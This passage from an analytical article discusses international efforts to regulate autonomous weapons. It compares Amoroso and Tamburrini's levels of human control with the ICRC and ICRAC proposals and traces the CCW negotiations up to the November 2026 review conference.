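- on the situations of use, so that civilians and civilian objects are absent or, in Amoroso's description, clearly separated from the targets;
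- on the weapon's independence, since a person must supervise it and be able to step in and switch it off in time.

The ICRC (2026) repeated the proposal in March 2026, citing the St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as precedents.

If a sentry gun covered a stretch of desert where only soldiers go, the ICRC would forbid it to fire at them on its own, even though no civilian would be at risk. Under the bridge rules, states could agree to L3 for the gun, so that it would pick out a soldier and a guard would check that the soldier was not wounded or surrendering before approving the shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini interpret the ICRC's proposal as stricter than this, requiring L1 or L2 whenever the target is a person. That interpretation seems too strict, because a gun that waits for approval does not use force without human intervention, so it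 is not an AWS on the usual definition and the prohibition would not cover it. Under either interpretation, a person has to decide before each shot.

The result is different if the soldiers are in a tank. A tank is military by nature, so under the ICRC's limits a supervised AWS could attack it in the desert without prior approval, which amounts to L4. Amoroso and Tamburrini's bridge rules protect the soldiers more, because they treat an occupied vehicle like the people inside and still require approval.

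Amoroso and Tamburrini emphasise that their model puts weapons that no rule mentions under L1 or L2, whereas the ICRC would permit any AWS outside its two prohibitions, subject to its limits. They admit that these limits would leave few uses for the lower levels of control. They still prefer the strict default, because a state could otherwise build a weapon that the drafters of the prohibitions had not foreseen. The ICRC's approach has a practical advantage, though, because states could agree on it once, without negotiating over particular types and models of weapon.

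### ICRAC's position in 2019 and 2025

Amoroso and Tamburrini's working paper carried ICRAC's name, but its approach differed from the group's earlier statements. Speaking for ICRAC in March 2019, Asaro told the GGE that states wanting "genuine meaningful human control" would, by definition, not use AWS. For every attack, Asaro wanted enough time to deliberate about the target, as well as the awareness and the means of aborting that ICRAC had asked for in 2014. According to ICRAC's text of the speech, Asaro also thought it "far too complex" to describe how people control every weapon type in every context. Five months later, the working paper proposed to regulate exceptions by type, model and use.

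This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "autonomous". If it means free of human control, Asaro's claim is true by definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the American definition, under which a weapon can be autonomous even if a supervisor has a veto. But they and Asaro also disagree about which weapons are acceptable. Iron Dome gives its operators no time to deliberate, so it does not meet Asaro's conditions, though Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it.

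By May 2025 the positions were closer. Asaro again spoke for the group, at an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly. ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) follows the ICRC's two tiers and accepts that regulated AWS may target objects that are military by nature, provided people can safely supervise the weapons. It opposes automated attacks on civilian objects, even those that have become lawful targets because an army uses them. Deciding how much harm to accept in such an attack means weighing human lives against a military aim, and ICRAC regards any number a program assigns to them as arbitrary.

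ICRAC also opposes AWS that target people. Asaro argued that an attack on a tank is meant to remove a threat, though the crew may die, whereas a weapon that hunts people is meant to kill them. Its designers would in effect "pre-authorize" the moral judgement. This distinction is not very secure. A rifleman is also a threat, and the commander who sends an AWS against him may want only to remove it. Nobody makes a moral judgement about the individual members of the tank crew either. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this difficulty by treating occupied vehicles like people, but this means they would forbid some supervised attacks that ICRAC now accepts.

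### Choosing targets from a fast list

In 2025 ICRAC was also worried about decision-support systems, software that proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. These systems are not AWS, because a person chooses what to attack. They are at L2 on the five-level scale, which is an acceptable default for every weapon under the 2019 paper.

ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), dated 11 April, challenges that confidence. Targeting software learns from data that sorts people into vague categories, such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, then looks for others whose digital traces fit the pattern. Suspicion can therefore rest on statistics and association instead of anything a person has been seen to do. The submission cites Human Rights Watch research on Gaza, according to which Israeli targeting tools rely on surveillance of all Palestinian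 residents. Greater speed makes errors harder to catch, and ICRAC concludes that faster target generation makes human judgment "impossible or, de facto, meaningless". ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) similarly warns of systems that produce target lists faster than people can verify the targets are lawful.

For example, an officer who received 200 suggestions in a ten-hour shift would have three minutes for each, with no breaks. The officer would still choose every target, so the attacks would count as L2. ICRAC gives no figures for how long real operators take, and its conclusion would not apply to a slow system that produced a few well-documented suggestions. But it does expose a gap in the model, because Sharkey had accepted L2 only if the person could deliberate, and Amoroso and Tamburrini left that condition out of their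 scale.

Their requirements for training and explainable design would help, but even a good explanation is of little use to someone without time to read it. In 2021 they warned of this danger at L4, where ever faster weapons would leave "only the illusion" of meaningful control. The same reasoning applies at L2. States could treat the speed of target generation as another property that calls for stricter control, or set a minimum time for each decision. Moving from L2 to L1 might change little if the officer's whole picture of the battlefield came from the same software.

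In the 2025 text, Amoroso discusses one kind of decision support, the software that armed forces already use in planning to estimate an explosion's radius, the spread of fragments and the damage to nearby buildings. Amoroso considers these estimates reliable, but would leave it to people to judge an attack's military value and decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

### Amoroso on existing law and new law

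The 2025 text is a chapter in a Polish volume on AI and society. An Italian article of the same year, *La disciplina dei sistemi d’arma autonomi nel diritto internazionale umanitario*, discusses the same material. Amoroso begins the chapter with the law in force. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", and one of the eleven guiding principles repeats this duty almost word for word. Reviewers can assess an ordinary weapon mostly by looking at the weapon itself, but for an AWS they must also ask whether it can follow the rules on targeting, and where it can do so.

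Amoroso thinks that machines can already recognise a radar by its signal or a tank by its shape, but cannot reliably recognise a civilian who has joined the fighting or a school that has become an arms depot. An AWS may therefore pursue targets of opportunity only in places such as deserts or the sea, where civilians are absent or clearly separated from the targets. Someone must also be able to stop it, as far as that is feasible. This is more permissive than the 2019 treaty proposal, which would require a person to approve each attack even in a desert, but here Amoroso is describing existing law, not proposing a treaty.

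Amoroso finds existing law "reasonably satisfactory" but still wants a treaty, partly because soldiers need rules they can apply without complicated legal interpretation. A treaty could also set up monitoring and peer review, and add rules based on ethics, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS, which Amoroso calls the most notable innovation in the two-tier approach. This reliance on ethics fits poorly with the 2017 article, which derived the dignity argument from norms already in force. Otherwise, Amoroso sees the two-tier approach as broadly compatible with meaningful human control, and even a concrete version of it, although the ICRC does not use the phrase.

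Amoroso credits civil society's persistent lobbying with bringing the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which brought in countries outside the CCW and made it easier to compare positions. Amoroso saw no major result from the New York discussions beyond that.

The GGE chair's rolling text called for human control appropriate to the context without defining "appropriate". Amoroso suggests using the what, where and how of the bridge rules to decide. A weapon that looks for civilians taking part in the fighting in a city would need tighter control than one that intercepts missiles over a desert. This version of the proposal leaves out the five levels and the strict default. It would be easier to fit into the chair's text, but without the default each government might judge for itself how much control was appropriate.

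### Work with NATO and the Italian defence ministry

According to a biography on the publisher Lexxion's website, Amoroso co-authored a NATO report on keeping AI-based systems under meaningful human control. Mark Draper and Jurriaan van Diggelen chaired HFM-330, the working group behind the report. In 2023 the Italian defence minister appointed Amoroso as an academic member of the commission drafting Italy's manual of international law applicable to military operations. Amoroso's (2024) CV lists both roles alongside membership of ICRAC.

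Amoroso fears that a treaty on AWS could end up like the one banning nuclear weapons, which only about half of its initial supporters have ratified and no nuclear power has joined. As a second-best strategy for the short to medium term, Amoroso suggests that states write similar rules on AWS into their military manuals, ideally modelled on the ICRC's proposal. If enough manuals agreed, they could contribute to new customary law. Only the American manual had specific provisions on AWS when Amoroso wrote, but Italy and Britain were revising theirs.

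This route does not require consensus in Geneva, but it relies on governments that oppose a treaty to adopt comparable limits voluntarily. Those governments could later rewrite their manuals, just as American officials could override the 2012 directive.

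## States' positions and the review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE until the end of 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a provision that a later treaty, declaration or set of guidelines might contain. SIPRI explains that "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. States could therefore work on the same draft whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

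The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote that draft. His "rolling text" of 2024 combined the proposals that states had made, and he revised it as they commented. It had five sections, called boxes, beginning with a description of LAWS and the application of humanitarian law to them.

### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The rolling text described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without it. This would have made human control a legal requirement in its own right, as Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted.

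Delegates were still debating what the formula meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). The United States opposed it, along with "meaningful human control" and other fixed formulas, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, kept the formula, but In den Bosch moved it from Box II, on humanitarian law, to Box III. In its place, Box II ended with a clause drawn from the Geneva Conventions, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply even where no treaty rule does. In den Bosch presented the changes to observers in January 2026, as Acheson (2026) recounts in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. At the March 2026 session, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the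 Conference on Disarmament (2026) fully supported the formula but accepted the move because the chair intended to elaborate on it in Box III.

The GGE adopted its elements in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after stopping the clock on the last official day. By then it had dropped "context-appropriate" and agreed on the wording "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The clarification was needed because "human" now describes only the judgment, and a computer can also control a weapon.

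In den Bosch presented the result to the review conference's preparatory committee a week later. According to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript, he described control and human judgment as a requirement for complying with the law of armed conflict. So the GGE ended up treating human control as a means of obeying existing law, whereas in 2024 its absence would have been enough to make a weapon illegal. Italy told the same meeting that people may exercise the control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the area, the time and the type of target and then leaves the weapon alone could call this indirect control. On the five-level scale, this arrangement is L5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude except under very tight limits.

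Türkiye stated a similar reading before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, and not to require constant direct control. Other states do not necessarily share that reading, but Italy's description is compatible with it.

The same day, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood its description of LAWS. The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. It covers a weapon if people name only a category of target and the weapon finds the members itself. This is different from attacking a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew nearly the same line in 2019, between missiles fired at an identified group of tanks and Brimstone's kill box. But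 in the GGE's text, the line helps determine whether the elements apply to a weapon, not how much control the weapon needs.

### What the last week removed

Some of the losses came from the chair's attempts to find wording everyone could accept. On 3 September, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that, as Austria noted, covered manufacturing among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could cause the whole package to fail.

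The package survived further deletions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development or ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mexico had welcomed three of those four terms days earlier, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

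The draft had never included the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) asked for it again in August, along with a rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature. The elements keep the two-tier outline, prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating others. That prohibition adds little, because using such a weapon is already unlawful.

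The table compares the elements with the six things that Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted in a treaty.

| Proposed in 2019 | Elements of September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble on ethical and legal concerns | Humanitarian law reaffirmed, ethics left out | Weaker |
| General rule that all weapons must be under MHC | Control and human judgment for LAWS only, to comply with the law | Weaker |
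| Training on the limits of autonomy and on automation bias | General measures to reduce risk; the 3 September draft had safeguards on bias | Probably weaker |
| Interpretable and explainable design | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | Weaker |
| L1 or L2 by default, with bridge rules for exceptions | No levels, default or bridge rules | Absent |
| Transparency, verification and confidence-building | National measures only | Probably absent |

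The last row is uncertain because France listed "verification measures" among the contents, though it probably meant states' checks on their own weapons. The United States was still proposing voluntary exchanges between states as future work, and Türkiye insisted that the report did not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

The difference in the fourth row is larger than it may look. A commander can understand a weapon's expected effects by knowing from tests that it usually hits tanks and rarely hits tractors. Explainability would also require the weapon to show why it is attacking this particular vehicle. A supervisor needs that information to catch a mistake before it happens.

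In den Bosch thanked civil society and academia for their expertise but did not credit any particular proposal. The overlaps with the 2019 paper therefore do not establish its influence, and most of them concern ideas that many other groups and governments also proposed.

### What states wanted next

Austria argued in September that the technology was advancing too fast for another round of discussions, and that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. It complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a protocol from what was left. Panama agreed, and suggested that if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days at most.

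Switzerland had once promoted a compliance-based approach relying on national weapons reviews, but now wanted a legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. France was ready to negotiate but would accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It held that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that they can reduce the harm war does. It also called human control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A treaty based on that view could add little to the guiding principles of 2019.

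The United States was less blunt. It praised the new description of LAWS and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for several more years to work on questions the GGE had not settled, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed subgroups on legal and technical issues. This work would produce a more detailed account of existing law, useful to soldiers and weapons reviewers, but would not oblige the United States to accept any new limit.

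Several other governments also wanted to go slowly. India asked for more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies, noting that states face different security situations. Türkiye said that the GGE's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. China supports a binding instrument in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe". That means after states agree on definitions and scope, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. The September description of LAWS could count as progress towards such an agreement, but at the preparatory committee China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all.

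Italy supports a two-tier approach. *Italy's participation in the second 2025 session* (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2025) names an additional CCW protocol as Italy's aim and calls for appropriate human control throughout a weapon's life cycle. In September 2026 Italy admitted that it had begun the process with higher ambitions, but it welcomed the elements as something to refine when negotiating a future instrument. It asked the review conference for "an agreed approach" without demanding negotiations. The protocol Italy wants would regulate many of the weapons that the Italian researchers sought to ban in their 2019 appeal.

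### The October proposals and the size of the majority

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a protocol. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. The proposal took the September elements as its starting point and specified no prohibitions. Magnus Løvold's newsletter on the laws of war favours a treaty.

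On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the review conference's committee on new protocols, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

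That vote may overstate the support for a treaty, since an "instrument" need not be binding. Other counts are lower:

- In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. France and Germany were among them, but the United Kingdom was not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.
- By early September 2026, Human Rights Watch put the number ready to negotiate at 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, more than half of the 128.
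- Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states for a binding instrument, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announces.

In October, Løvold had already said that 130 countries favoured a treaty, so the total depends a good deal on what counts as support. Campaigners also have an interest in a high number. But even the lowest 2026 count includes a majority of the parties, though under the consensus rule a majority could not adopt anything.

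### The review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), again written by a campaigner. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and some of the details come from what delegates said in the corridors.

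Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another sentence, the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

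On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. During the night this changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By then, the pro-treaty states had given up the guarantee of a binding result.

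Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase had been removed. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

News reports agree on the result but present it differently. *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社), announced that states had agreed to draw up an instrument regulating autonomous weapons within two years. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, led with the failure to open negotiations on binding rules. It explains that the GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Since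 the GGE works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation.

The new mandate is still a small advance on the old one. Until 2026 the GGE was working on elements for an instrument that might never exist, and now it has to produce the instrument. According to Sputnik's report, the conference's president expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which ones states may only regulate. That would bring back the subject Russia had removed from the mandate a few hours earlier. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision set out no clear path to a binding text.

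### Two forecasts from 2019

The GGE never tested Amoroso and Tamburrini's hope that negotiable exceptions would soften the military powers' resistance. It reached agreement largely by deleting provisions that a state opposed, and the text had no strict default to which exceptions could apply. Exceptions would probably not have won over Russia anyway, because it rejected new restrictions in general, and a list of internationally approved exceptions would let other states decide how Russia controls its weapons.

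Exceptions might better satisfy governments with narrower concerns. Türkiye, for instance, wanted assurance that the text allowed autonomous functions for self-protection, and L4 already permits a ship to shoot down incoming missiles under supervision. The technical subgroups that the United States requested would also be a sensible place to discuss weapons type by type, although American diplomats wanted them to clarify the law, not add to it.

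The other forecast was that the CCW would not soon take up a mandate to negotiate and that states might go elsewhere. The first part was right, since the CCW still had no such mandate seven years later. States have only partly moved elsewhere. In December 2024 the General Assembly called informal talks in New York for the following year, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). 166 states voted in favour, but opponents limited the talks to two days, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. The Assembly still looked to the CCW for the actual negotiations in its 2025 resolution, as did the First Committee in its vote of October 2026.

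After the review conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act outside the CCW. Some supporters of a treaty disagree. South Africa, which had asked for a clear negotiating mandate, warned in September that splitting the talks among several forums would deepen divisions. Panama and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to another route, Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. That majority seems to exist, but trying to adopt a protocol at such a conference could lead to the same dispute over consensus.

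A separate treaty, like the one on anti-personnel mines, would avoid the veto, and its drafters could include the strict default and bridge rules of the 2019 paper. The United States and Israel, which make Phalanx and Iron Dome respectively, would probably not join. The treaty's negotiated exceptions for those systems would then cover weapons made by states outside it.
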